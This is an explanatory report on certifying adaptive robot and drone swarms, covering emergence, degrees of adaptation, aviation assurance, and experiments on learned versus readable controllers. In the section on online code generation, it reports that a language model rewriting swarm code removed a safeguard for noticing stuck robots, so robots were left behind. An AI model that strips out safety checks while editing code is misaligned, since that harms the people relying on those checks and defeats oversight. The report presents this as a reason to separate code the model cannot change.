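# Testing and certifying robot and drone swarms that adapt while operating

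## How swarms change their behaviour and what certification asks for

A robot swarm is a group of robots or drones whose joint behaviour arises largely from each member acting on local information from its own sensors and its neighbours' transmissions. Robot swarms are modelled on ant colonies and starling flocks. An ant colony has no "brain" ant, as *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?* (2017) puts it, and a robot swarm likewise has no chain of command. Engineers have proposed swarms for search and rescue, environmental monitoring, harvesting and other work over large areas.

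Many swarms run the same program throughout their service, but others change their own behaviour while they work. These are harder to certify because certification, the formal acceptance by an authority or authorised body that a system meets set requirements, normally covers one fixed design. If the design then alters itself, someone has to explain which evidence still applies, and for how long.

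### What makes a group of robots a swarm

Each robot follows a policy, which is a rule or function that maps what the robot senses to what it does. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) describes robots with a very short policy. Their only sensor detects whether another robot is in view. A robot turns as sharply as it can in one direction when it sees another robot, and in the other direction when it doesn't. Under the right conditions, a group of these robots settles into a rotating circle. The circle is an emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that results from interactions between members and that nobody programmed into any one of them.

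Definitions of emergence differ on borderline cases. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) counts a pattern as emergent only if an observer finds it interesting by some chosen measure. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) sets no such condition and also covers transitions between patterns. The broader definition is more useful for safety work because a pile-up does the same damage whether or not anyone thought to measure it.

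Vega and Nowzari define a swarm by six conditions: several members, similar members, a recognisable group behaviour, members that sense and act for themselves, local interaction, and no leader or outside control. Drone light shows are often called swarms, but they don't meet this definition because the drones follow a choreographer's plan, so they neither act for themselves nor operate without central direction. The definition is strict. It would exclude robots that know which shape they are supposed to form, and only 4 of the 13 published definitions that Vega and Nowzari compare contain all six conditions. The looser definition at the start of this section is enough to distinguish a swarm from a choreographed fleet.

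The difference matters to a certifier because the choreography exists as a file. Before take-off, an engineer can check every drone's planned position at every moment for conflicts. A swarm has no such file, and a certifier can't reliably tell from recorded flights which kind of system flew them. Vega and Nowzari describe four systems that trace an identical circle, including a single rigid wheel, objects on preset paths and robots that react to one another. They add that systems that look alike in controlled conditions can behave very differently once something disturbs them.

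Policies also differ in how readable they are to outsiders. Some are behaviour specifications, explicit descriptions such as state machines or behaviour trees that people and tools can read. A learned policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour is encoded in many numerical weights. A policy is inspectable if someone other than the developer, such as a certifier, can read and analyse it. This is separate from being interoperable, which means working with other makers' products through agreed interfaces. A drone could exchange position messages with every other brand and still run software that nobody outside the company has seen.

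A working example is a swarm of 20 drones that inspect the underside of a long bridge and must stay at least 1 metre apart. Each drone uses its neighbours' positions to decide how much room to leave and which stretch of the bridge to inspect next. The drones adapt their spacing and their division of the work as they operate.

### Four degrees of change

In the mildest kind of change, robots respond to conditions by switching between behaviours that the developer wrote in advance. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), does not count this as adaptation. Its example is an onboard process that looks up its settings in a table by airspeed and temperature. The process changes its behaviour, but only in ways an engineer worked out beforehand.

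Even a switch between two behaviours takes time in a swarm, and during it the group passes through arrangements that belong to neither. The robots in *Assignment-Free Swarm Navigation via Adaptive Target-Field Planning and Mean-Shift Exploration* (2026) change formation as they travel. Just after one change from a ring to a line, the measure of how far the robots had entered the new target shape fell to 20%, and their coverage of it fell to 10%.

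A swarm can also adjust its parameters while keeping the same rules. *From robot swarms to ethical robots* (Winfield, 2015) describes foraging robots with two adjustable parameters: how long to search before giving up, and how long to rest before going out again. A robot that finds food shortens its rest, and one that fails lengthens it. A collision during a search suggests crowding, so the robot searches for less time and rests for longer. Robots returning to the nest also report success or failure, and the others adjust in response. As a result, the share of robots out foraging follows the food supply without any robot controlling it.

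Developers can set adaptation bounds for such a swarm, which are stated limits on how far it may change its own behaviour, such as a shortest and a longest rest time. These bounds apply to the settings inside each robot. The number of robots out foraging emerges from how the robots behave together, so somebody still has to calculate or measure the combined effect of the permitted settings.

A robot that learns a new policy changes the function itself, typically the weights of a neural network. Experimenters have had robots do this during operation. The robot's next action then depends on what has happened to it so far, and Wilkinson and colleagues observe that only someone who knows its learning history can predict its performance. They also worry that the robot may take too long to learn a good solution, or may fit its policy to noise in the sensor data.

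The most adaptive swarms can write new plans or code. The system in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) combines a large language model with temporal logic, a formal notation for the order and timing of events, and revises the robots' plans during a mission. It does this when a robot fails or when a new task or resource appears, even one of an unfamiliar type. A cloud server assigns tasks to groups of robots before each robot gets its own part, so the swarm has considerable central direction. Nobody can list all the plans the system might produce, but an assessor can examine the planner and any checks a plan must pass before the robots act on it.

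For the bridge drones, the four degrees might look like this:

| Degree of change | What the drones do | What exists before take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between fixed behaviours | Go from a line to a grid when the wind rises | Both formations and the rule for switching |
| Retuning parameters within bounds | Widen their spacing from 1.2 to 1.6 metres | The spacing rule and its permitted range |
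| Learning a new policy | Find a different way of passing one another near a pier | A starting policy and a learning method |
| Writing new plans or code | Divide the bridge afresh after two drones fail | A planner and its checks |

### Learning in the air and retraining on the ground

Online adaptation is a change that a system makes to its own behaviour during operation, based on its experience. A developer can get some of the same benefit by collecting flight data, retraining the model offline, testing the result and installing it as an approved update. Between updates, each drone runs a frozen model, which is a learned model whose parameters do not change during use.

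The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) makes the same distinction between "learned AI" and "learning AI". Each new version of a learned system goes through safety assurance before release. A learning system keeps changing in service and produces versions faster than anyone could qualify them, so the FAA expects assurance to cover the learning itself and regards how to do this as a research question. In its 2024 guidance, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, ruled out accepting online learning "at this stage".

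Retraining on the ground can still leave a swarm with a mix of versions. If 12 of the 20 drones have the new version and 8 still have the old one, evidence from 20 identical drones no longer applies to the fleet.

### What an assessor needs to see

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. For the bridge drones, an engineer would verify by proof, simulation or measurement that no two drones come within 1 metre of each other. Validation means checking that the requirements and the system suit the real use. A 1-metre gap may be enough in a hangar but too small under a bridge, where gusts push drones sideways. The fleet could then pass verification and still be unfit for the job.

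Validation is hard to do without real robots because of the reality gap, the difference between how a controller performs in simulation and on real robots. Swarm research has mostly stayed in simulation. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, reviewed 330 recent papers on multi-robot and swarm methods and found that 8% included any outdoor experiment and only 1% included one with more than three drones.

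A developer can bring the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The case needs an operational design domain, the conditions in which the developer declares the system able to operate. For the drones, these might be daylight, moderate wind and a working radio link. Part of the argument may rest on runtime assurance, which uses onboard checks to override or restrict an untrusted controller when it is about to break a safety limit.

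The usual alternative is to certify against an established standard. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, thinks standards work well in conservative fields, where they incorporate lessons from earlier systems. He expects them to work less well where designs change faster than experience accumulates.

Either route normally leads to approval of a fixed configuration. Aviation assurance, as Wilkinson and colleagues describe it, assumes that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. This requires a system that does not change, because test results and proofs apply to the software version that was tested or the policy that was analysed. If the software changes, somebody has to show that the old results still apply.

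This requirement has long kept learning controllers out of commercial aircraft. Jacklin (2008) reported in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that truly adaptive flight control had still not been deployed commercially after about five decades of research, and attributed this to certification. Aircraft makers had reached gain scheduling, in which the controller takes its settings from a prepared table.

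### Safe drones can make an unsafe fleet

Even a swarm that does not adapt would be awkward to certify. Abeywickrama and Wilson (2023), in *AERoS*, point out that the international safety standards for service and industrial robots cover individual robots and omit hazards that emerge from the group. Their example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats in a public cloakroom. One requirement, which no test of a single robot could verify, is that the robots together come within 2 metres of a person no more than ten times in 1,000 seconds of faultless operation.

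The 1-metre rule for the bridge drones is also a requirement on the group, because it has to hold for every pair of drones at once. Twenty drones form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and forty would form 780. The collision-avoidance systems used on larger aircraft would not help much. Phillips and colleagues note that these systems work pairwise or centrally and aim for wide separation, so a swarm in close formation would set off constant false alarms.

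Suppose the 20 drones hover in a line that fills a bay 20 metres long, and ignore the width of the drones. The line has 19 gaps, so every gap can be 1 metre with 1 metre to spare. The drones at one end then respond to gusts by widening their gaps to 1.2 metres. Each of these drones, judged on its own, has become more cautious. But once 15 gaps have widened, they take up 18 metres, and the remaining four gaps share 2 metres, or half a metre each, which breaks the rule. A designer could prevent this, for instance by making neighbouring drones agree on spacing before either moves, but only after looking at the whole line.

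It is just as hard to tell from one member how a fault will spread through a group. Winfield studied ten ground robots that move together towards an infrared beacon. If one robot fails completely, the others go round it as an obstacle. If only its motors fail, the effect is worse, because the others still treat it as part of the group and it holds them in place. With one such failure, the ten robots took 870 seconds on average to get free.

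Winfield estimates that this recovery time grows in proportion to the size of the swarm, and that the swarm can cope with about 10% of its members in this state at once. If each robot fails on average once in 8 hours, ten robots can expect 0.3 failures in the time they need to recover from one, and can tolerate one. Forty robots can expect nearly five but tolerate only four. This is a rough calculation for one laboratory swarm, but it goes against the common belief that more robots make a swarm more robust. Winfield too concludes that engineers need to revise their assumptions about robustness and scale.

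A swarm's success at its task is also weak evidence that each member was safe along the way. The formation-changing robots in *Assignment-Free Swarm Navigation* completed their run without contact, but the smallest gap between two of them was about 1.5 centimetres.

### When the approved behaviour is no longer the behaviour in use

If a single robot learns while operating, earlier evidence may no longer describe it. The FAA warns that such a system may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety profile, and suggests that new rules might require active monitoring or recurrent certification.

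In a swarm, a change in one robot also casts doubt on the approval of robots that have not changed. If one of the 20 drones learns to brake later, this directly affects the 19 pairs it belongs to. It also changes the conditions the other 19 drones face, since a drone's surroundings in a swarm consist largely of other drones. Their software may be identical to the version the authority approved, but the tests behind that approval were based on neighbours that braked earlier. If the 19 then adapt to the drone that brakes later, its surroundings change too, and further changes can spread through the fleet.

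Testing every combination of settings is infeasible. If each of 20 drones has just three spacing settings, the fleet has 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, joint settings, not counting differences in wind or position. Field tests and simulations cover only particular instances of a swarm's behaviour. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) gives this limit as a reason to use mathematical methods, though it adds that large swarms are difficult for those methods too. For evidence to remain valid after the drones first adapt, it has to concern something that stays fixed, such as the bounds on their adaptation, an onboard check that they cannot alter, or the procedure by which they learn.

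## Experiments with robots that learn during operation

### Retuning a fixed program

Adaptive foraging leaves most of a robot's program untouched, so a certifier has plenty to examine. In the foraging robots that Winfield describes, only the search time and the rest time change. Liu, Winfield and Sa, in *A Macroscopic Probabilistic Model of Adaptive Foraging in Swarm Robotics Systems*, give the rule in full. Each robot runs a fixed state machine: it rests in the nest, goes out, searches, grabs food, carries it home and rests again. Its rest time T at step k + 1 follows from its rest time at step k:

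T(k + 1) = T(k) + αC(k) − βP(k) + γF(k) − ηR(k)

C is 1 if the robot has just run into another robot's path while searching, and 0 otherwise. P and F reflect its teammates' recent successes and failures. R is 1 if the robot has just brought food home and −1 if it has come back with nothing. The developer picks α, β, γ and η beforehand, and they stay fixed. Suppose all four are 10 seconds and a robot's rest time is 60 seconds. If it brings food home, its rest time falls to 50 seconds. If two teammates then return with nothing while it is resting, its rest time rises to 70 seconds.

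An assessor can read the state machine and the update rule before the robots start work, and can later recalculate any rest time from a log. But the rule doesn't limit how long or short the rest time can become, so a developer who wanted such limits would have to add them.

Liu, Winfield and colleagues (2007), in *Towards energy optimization*, found that the swarm responds to changes in its environment in a way that nobody could deduce from the individual robots. Liu, Winfield and Sa therefore wrote equations for the average number of robots in each state, and compared them with simulations of eight robots, run ten times at each of five rates of food growth. The equations predicted the swarm's energy well, though less accurately where food was scarcest. They also showed that the adaptive swarm, with its hand-picked α, β, γ and η, gained less energy than it could have. Liu and Winfield, in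 *Modeling and optimization of adaptive foraging in swarm robotic systems*, later used a model of this kind to find better values.

Castello, Yamamoto and colleagues applied a related rule to real robots in *Adaptive Foraging for Simulated and Real Robotic Swarms*. A resting robot goes out with probability S<sup>n</sup> / (S<sup>n</sup> + θ<sup>n</sup>), where S is the shortage of food in the nest, θ is the robot's threshold and n is fixed for the whole run. If S is 10 and n is 2, the probability is 80% at a threshold of 5, 50% at 10 and 31% at 15. During operation the robot changes only θ, raising or lowering it by a fixed step depending on whether the shortage has grown or shrunk. Robots with this rule spent less time in collisions. This is closer to a safety result than most of what follows, although Castello and colleagues were interested in it mainly because it helped the swarm keep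 itself supplied.

### Adjusting a few coefficients over a frozen network

*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) applies the same principle to a flight controller that uses a neural network. The team first flew a drone for a total of 12 minutes in six steady winds of up to 22 km/h, trained the network on the data, and then froze its weights. The network's outputs, φ, describe patterns of aerodynamic force that occur in any wind. The controller estimates the force at a given moment as φa, where a is a short list of coefficients that specify how much of each pattern is present.

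Only the coefficients change in flight. The controller runs 50 times a second and corrects them based on how far the drone is from its planned path and how far the predicted force is from the measured one. O'Connell and colleagues decided against adapting the whole network because an onboard computer could not do it fast enough and the network might produce unpredictable outputs that make the drone unstable.

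The drone flew a figure-of-eight test course in a wind tunnel. In wind of 43.6 km/h, about twice the strongest wind in the training data, its mean position error was 8.7 cm. A conventional controller without this kind of adaptation averaged 21.6 cm, and the best of the established adaptive controllers averaged 10.1 cm. Outdoors, in a light breeze, the error was 7.5 cm. The 85 cm wide drone also flew through gates 110 cm wide.

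This arrangement is attractive to a certifier because the network, the update rule and the number of coefficients are all settled before take-off, and position error directly affects how much room a drone needs. The measurements are more limited than they look, however. Each wind-tunnel figure comes from six laps of 6.28 seconds, less than 40 seconds of flight, and the mean error doesn't show the largest error. O'Connell and colleagues also tested one drone at a time. Under the bridge, some of the wind on each drone would come from its neighbours' rotors, and the training data contained only steady winds, which are unlike that airflow.

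### Robots that pass controllers to one another

In embodied evolution, robots copy, alter and select controllers among themselves while they work, with no central computer controlling the process. *Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) describes the first working example, in which eight small robots had to reach a lamp in the middle of a pen measuring 1.3 by 2 metres. Each robot's controller was a neural network with four weights, each a whole number from −8 to 7.

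The robots improved their controllers as follows:

1. Each robot keeps a score, which Watson and colleagues call energy. It goes up when the robot reaches the lamp and down slightly whenever the robot broadcasts.
2. A robot broadcasts one of its four weights at a time, often changed by 1 at random. The higher its energy, the more often it broadcasts.
3. A robot within about 4 cm may overwrite its own weight with the one it receives. The lower its energy, the more likely it is to do so.

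Weights from successful robots therefore tend to spread. Watson and colleagues did six 140-minute runs, starting with every weight at zero. Within 20 minutes the robots were together reaching the lamp about four times a minute, and they eventually outperformed the best controller the experimenters could tune by hand. In a statistical test, the probability that evolution really did better was 0.935, a little under the usual standard. Many of the robots settled on a looping path that looks less direct than the hand-designed one, and some approached the lamp in reverse.

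Two behaviours stayed outside the evolving network. One sent a robot back to the edge of the pen after it reached the lamp, and the other turned a robot that seemed to be stuck against a wall or another robot. A certifier could examine both, and could even test every possible controller. Four weights with 16 possible values each give 16<sup>4</sup>, or 65,536, controllers, which one robot could test in about 46 days at a minute each. But the eight robots may all hold different controllers at any moment, and there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> ways to assign controllers to them.

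The history of the swarm would also be hard to recover. Watson and colleagues' hardware did not let them monitor the exchanges between their robots. After an accident in such a swarm, an investigator could read the weights in a robot but not trace where they came from.

By 2017 researchers had run embodied evolution with 100 or more simulated robots, and many had also used real ones. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto reviewed this work in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017) and judged the solved tasks, such as navigation, surveillance and foraging, to be of limited interest because they were so simple. They also point out that evolution is only partly driven by how well robots score on the task. A robot has to meet others to pass on its controller, so behaviour that leads to more meetings can spread even if it does nothing for the task. This is a problem in a fleet whose main safety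 rule is that robots keep apart.

Bredeche and colleagues acknowledge that robots may adapt in ways users don't want, and that users can't be expected to supervise the adaptation closely. They still want to restrict it as little as possible, so that the robots can keep finding new behaviours. I doubt a certifier could accept this without some fixed layer beneath the adaptation, and the reset and unsticking behaviours in the original experiment are at best a small start on one.

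### Learning while the neighbours learn

A robot that learns from experience relies on what worked before working again. When several robots learn at once, each one's training conditions keep changing because the other robots' behavior is part of them. Machine-learning researchers call this non-stationarity.

Suppose two of the bridge drones meet at a pier. A drone that goes first saves 10 seconds if its neighbour gives way, but loses 30 seconds if the neighbour doesn't, because both then have to back off. If the neighbour gives way with probability p, going first saves 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30 seconds on average. When p is 0.9, that is a gain of 6 seconds, so the drone learns to go first. But the neighbour is learning too, and may also learn to go first. Once it gives way only half the time, the first drone loses 10 seconds on average by going first, even though its own behaviour hasn't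 changed.

Another difficulty in embodied evolution is that nobody returns the robots to a common starting point before each trial, so a good controller may start in a bad position and get a low score. Bredeche and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to retest promising controllers. Retesting helps with bad luck, but the neighbours may have changed by the second test. In the experiment by Watson and colleagues, a robot also kept its energy when it received a new weight, so a poor controller could spread for a while because of the previous controller's score.

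Individual scores can also mislead when robots share a task. If every robot heads for the largest patch of food, each may be choosing sensibly while the swarm collects less than it could. Bredeche and colleagues found no general way for robots in the field to work out how much each contributes to the group's result.

Developers often avoid these problems by training the robots together and then freezing the policy. During training, a central program scores the robots' performance using data from all of them. The developers remove this program before deployment, and each robot then acts on local information. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* uses this method and also limits the network's outputs to a set range of physical parameters. *EgoSwarm* (2026) likewise trains with a central "teacher" and removes it before each robot runs the shared policy.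 In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026) trained robots in simulation to serve several machines, then ran the policies on real robots with their arms disabled. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), training in simulation before deployment is common in robotics, though some developers adapt the policy during operation.

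Theory is of limited use for robots that keep learning. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) analyses robots that copy better-performing neighbours, mostly where the policy consists of one or a few physical parameters. It is still an open question how such copying works with large neural networks, and how fast robots should copy compared with learning for themselves.

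### Reinforcement learning on working fleets

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions and adjusts its policy towards those that earn more reward. *COHORT* (2026), a project on sharing computation among robots, lists the problems of doing this on hardware, which include the need for many trials, the safety risks and the danger of draining the batteries during early exploration. Its developers started from logs of the robots' earlier operation instead. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three kinds of robot and finds that some widely used default settings can do harm. An authority that wanted to approve a learning procedure would therefore have to approve its settings too.

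The clearest multi-robot figures come from tabletop tasks. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports how many attempts groups of robots, trained jointly, needed to reach 80% success at picking up and placing a bowl.

| Robots learning together | Attempts per robot | Attempts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 325 | 650 |
| 4 | 147 | 588 |
| 8 | 64 | 512 |

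Eight robots learned the task in about 25 minutes, while two robots took about two hours. Most of this gain comes from making attempts in parallel, since the totals across all robots differ much less than the figures per robot. A single robot needed about as many attempts as each robot in the group of four, which is far fewer than any group needed in total. One likely reason is that the robots in a group differed in hardware, background and camera angle, and some still performed poorly after others had mastered the task.

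*USER* (2026), a software system for learning on real robots, trained four robot arms at two sites 3 km apart to insert a peg. All four reached 100% success in about 2,600 seconds, roughly as fast as a single arm.

These experiments mostly avoid non-stationarity because each robot works on its own copy of the task, so one robot's progress doesn't change the task for the others. They are good evidence that robots can pool their experience, but weak evidence about drones that have to fly around one another.

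*Learning While Deploying* (2026) shows how a whole fleet might learn continuously in service. The system starts with a policy trained offline and installs it on every robot. The robots send their experience to a shared store while they work, a learning program updates the policy, and the system sends the latest version back to the fleet at intervals. When an operator steps in to correct a robot, the correction goes into the store as training data.

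A certifier can examine the starting policy and the learning procedure beforehand, but the policy in use soon changes. The regular release of new versions gives the certifier a chance to intervene, since the developer could hold each version back until it passes a set of tests. If the delay is long enough, this becomes the approved ground update that aviation authorities already prefer, but if it is short, the fleet may be running a version that nobody has tested.

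*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) covers learning across 96 robots and compares it with a method in which one robot learns by itself. In that method, a large model that turns images and instructions into actions stays frozen, and the robot learns a smaller policy that adjusts those actions. Operators mark each attempt as a success or failure, and take over during difficult parts of the task for 5 to 10 attempts at a time, as often as necessary, so the results also depend on their help. An assessor can study the frozen model as a fixed part, as in Neural-Fly, but the part that learns is a neural network rather than a short list of coefficients.

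### Language models that rewrite the program

A large language model can change much more of a swarm's behaviour in one step. In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich, 2025), robots moved forward in a square formation without any code for avoiding obstacles. When they got stuck, their current leader sent the language model a description of the situation and a request to improve the code. The leader installed the code it returned and sent it to its neighbours, which passed it on. The mission program changed, but the software the robots use to choose a leader and share information stayed the same.

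Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this once with six real robots, two of them drones tethered to the ceiling. They also ran 20 simulated trials with 34 robots and 15 obstacles, and 17 of the trials succeeded. In the three failures, the language model, while fixing something else, removed a safeguard that let the leader notice when other robots were stuck, and the swarm left some of them behind. The model could do this because the safeguard was in the part of the program it was allowed to rewrite. In their published procedure, the leader installs new code without testing it first. They suggest a stricter separation between code that can change and code that can't, which a certifier would also need.

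*Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026) puts more steps between the language model and the robots. An operator shows a hand gesture and describes in ordinary words what the robots should do in response. The language model then writes or edits a state machine, and the system compiles the code before accepting it. The operator can try the result in a simulator before using it on the robots. During operation, the robots respond to gestures without calling the language model.

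In 270 trials with three language models, 91.4% of the generated behaviours came close enough to hand-written versions, compared with 68.75% for new formation shapes with less detailed instructions. Three operators used the system to steer 50 simulated robots through mazes and ball-pushing tasks. They completed all 18 trials, although motion noise made some much slower. One operator needed 125 seconds and 26 gestures for a task without noise, and 720 seconds and 205 gestures with it.

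Nazzari and colleagues also show an update during a simulated mission. The operator stopped the robots and asked for two new gestures, one to stretch the formation vertically and one to stretch it horizontally. The update took 62 seconds, but both gestures then did the same thing. The operator noticed, and a second request fixed the fault in 25 seconds by changing one line. The faulty code had passed the automatic check because it was valid, even though it didn't do what the operator had asked for. The tests on real robots were simpler, with four robots in one demonstration and six in another, and used external motion tracking and a central computer to send the commands.

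This system gives a certifier more to examine than the other does, because someone can inspect a readable state machine during a pause before the robots move. The pause is useful only if the inspection covers behaviour as well as syntax. A monitor on each robot would still be worth having for faults that the inspection misses.

### Success rates and safety

Most of these experiments measured how well the robots did their job. Watson and colleagues counted arrivals at the lamp, Liu and colleagues measured energy, and studies of robot arms mainly measured success rates. Nazzari and colleagues measured similarity to a reference behaviour, completion time and the number of gestures. These measures do not cover how often a robot did something dangerous during the task.

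The position errors in O'Connell and colleagues and the collision times in Castello and colleagues are closer to the evidence a safety case needs. Operator interventions, which *Learning from Fleet Experience* records for its single-robot method, are harder to interpret. An operator may take over to prevent damage or to help the robot through a difficult step, and a falling number of interventions could mean that the robot has become safer or that the operator has become more relaxed. To be useful in a safety case, the record would have to give the reason for each intervention.

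Testers need to count failures during learning as well as afterwards. The eight robots that learned to place a bowl made 512 attempts to reach 80% success. That many failures is acceptable when each one means a misplaced bowl, but if a failure means two drones coming within 1 metre of each other under a bridge, the developer has to move the early attempts into simulation or a netted test area, or put a separate safety check between the learning policy and the motors.

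## Experiments comparing readable rules with neural controllers

When a swarm has changed its own behaviour, a certifier who wants to examine the new behaviour has to work from the form in which the robots store it. A state machine is much easier to read and reason about than the weights of a neural network. Researchers have compared the two on real robots for more than a decade, mostly to find out which works better, but they have also learned something about how much a reader can understand from each.

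### One drone's rules as a tree

A finite-state machine has a set of states, only one of which is active at a time, and conditions for switching between them. One of the bridge drones might have the states "inspect", "make room" and "fly home". It switches from "inspect" to "make room" when a neighbour comes within 1.5 metres, and switches back when the neighbour has gone. In a probabilistic state machine, when a condition is met, the switch happens only with a certain probability.

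A behaviour tree puts the same behaviours in order of priority. Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees*, explain how it works. At a fixed rate, a signal called a tick enters the tree at the top and travels down the branches. Each condition or action that it reaches returns success, failure or "running", which means that the action is still in progress. A sequence node tries its branches from left to right and stops at the first that fails or is still running. A selector node stops at the first that succeeds or is still running. For the drone, a selector could have three branches:

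1. If the battery is below 25%, fly home.
2. If a neighbour is within 1.5 metres, move away from it.
3. Inspect the next stretch of the bridge.

Suppose the battery is at 60% and a neighbour is 1.3 metres away. The first condition fails and the second holds, so the drone moves away.

A reviewer can find a fault in this tree without flying any drones. If the battery is at 20% and a neighbour is 1.1 metres away, the first branch applies and the drone flies home without making room. Swapping the first two branches fixes this, but then a drone in a crowd might keep making room until its battery is empty. The reviewer can see both problems and ask the developer which risk is worse. The tree doesn't show how much free space the drone will have, because that depends on the other 19 drones.

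A neural network for the same job takes in the battery level, the distances to neighbours and other readings as numbers, and gives out a speed and direction. In the simplest kind, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the drone's speed away from its neighbour is

2c − 0.9w − 0.8b − 0.6u

where c is how close the neighbour is, w is the wind, b is how empty the battery is and u is how much of the stretch remains uninspected, all on a scale from 0 to 1. If all four are 1, the result is −0.3, and the drone moves towards a neighbour that is already as close as the scale goes. So a reviewer can find a fault here too, with some arithmetic. But no part of the network states a 1.5-metre rule, and the reviewer has to check the effect of a close neighbour against every combination of the other inputs. With four weights that is easy. The simplest networks in the experiments below have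 50, and the one that serves as a comparison in *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms* (2024) has 427. Many networks also have hidden layers between inputs and outputs, and then the effect of one weight depends on the others.

### State machines and evolved networks on 20 robots

*AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2012) introduced a method that automatically assembles probabilistic state machines from a short list of hand-written modules and tunes the modules' settings in simulation. The modules are six behaviours (explore, stop, and move towards or away from a light or other robots) and six conditions for switching between them, based on floor colour, the number of robots nearby or chance. A state machine can have at most four states, with at most four ways out of each, so it fits on a page.

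Francesca and colleagues compared this with EvoStick, a method that evolves the weights of a neural network. The two methods also use different search algorithms, which could have explained any difference in results, so the team trained some networks with AutoMoDe's search algorithm. These never did better than EvoStick's.

In the broadest test, *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) compared Chocolate, a newer version of AutoMoDe, with nine ways of evolving neural networks and with robots that wandered at random. They used 20 e-pucks, which are two-wheeled robots 7 cm across, in a walled arena of 4.91 square metres. The five missions were gathering on one of two black patches, gathering at a home area, carrying imaginary food to a nest, crowding into a shelter and passing through a gate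 in the right direction. Each method produced ten controllers per mission, using up to 200,000 simulation runs to design each one. The team then ran every controller on the robots without changing it.

In simulation, the networks did about as well as the state machines and sometimes better. On real robots, the networks did only marginally better than random wandering, while the state machines lost much less performance. Robots with networks tended to bunch up, mostly against the walls. In the simulator, robots slide past walls and each other, but real ones get stuck. The simulated robots also followed neat circular paths, but the real robots, whose sensors and motors differ slightly from one to the next, could not maintain them.

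The random wanderers did much the same in simulation and in reality, so the simulator can't have been very inaccurate. Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that the networks had overfitted to details of the simulator that real robots don't share. The team also noticed that real behaviour departed further from the simulation as more robots crowded into the same area, which is a problem for safety arguments that rely on simulation.

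The controller that scores best in simulation can therefore be the wrong choice. Ligot and colleagues built behaviour trees from AutoMoDe's modules and compared them with Chocolate's state machines and EvoStick's networks, again on 20 robots. In a gathering task, the networks beat both readable forms in simulation but lost to both on the real robots. In a foraging task, all three did about equally well in simulation, but the networks used an unusual method, sending the robots round in circles that crossed both the food and the nest. The real robots made much smaller circles and ended up clustered near the light that marked the nest.

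### The size of the reality gap

Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, put numbers on the gap. They collected 1,021 controllers for 45 missions from seven earlier studies, all with e-pucks, and compared each controller's simulated score with its score on the robots:

error = ((simulated score − real score) / real score)²

Taking the square root gives the size of a typical miss.

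| Type of controller | Median error | Typical miss, relative to the real score |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved neural networks | almost 26 | about 5 times |
| State machines and trees built from modules | 0.1 | about 32% |
| Controllers by human designers | 0.08 | about 28% |

An evolved network with a simulated score of 60 would typically score about 10 on the robots. Even the readable controllers' error of roughly 30% is large if the score measures something like the distance between drones.

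Ligot and Birattari also tested whether simulation could at least identify the better of two controllers. Over 43,520 pairs, it did so 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Running the controllers in a simulation model other than the one used to design them raised this to 54% and cut the networks' median error from almost 26 to 1. A certifier could ask for this kind of rerun, which takes little extra work. It would expose some of the overfitting, though an error of 1 is still as large as the real score.

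New hardware can create a similar gap. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023) compares moving a controller from one type of robot to another with moving it from simulation to reality. If the bridge operator replaced its 20 drones with a newer model, the old flight results, like simulation results, might not predict how the new drones would behave.

### Readability or restriction

An earlier experiment suggests that readability does not explain the state machines' success. In *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014), five swarm researchers each invented a task for 20 e-pucks. Each then spent four hours on a task a colleague had invented, writing whatever code they liked, and another four hours on a different task, using only AutoMoDe's modules. They could test their work in simulation but not on the robots.

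The freely written code was readable, but it still performed disappointingly on the robots after scoring well in simulation. Across the five tasks, the researchers did best when they had to use the modules. AutoMoDe came second, ahead of both the free code and the evolved networks. Francesca and colleagues had expected the researchers to do better when they could write any code they liked. The sample was small, with five people who each had about two years' experience, but the result fits the overfitting explanation that a short list of modules gives a human or algorithmic designer fewer ways to exploit the quirks of a simulator.

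A readable controller can also fail badly. In *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics*, Scheper evolved a tree with only eight nodes to make a small flapping-wing drone find a window and fly through it. It succeeded 88% of the time in simulation but almost never on the real drone. Adjusting the tree by hand raised success on the real drone to 54%, compared with 46% for a hand-designed tree after tuning. The tree's readability helped with the repair but had not led anyone to foresee the failure.

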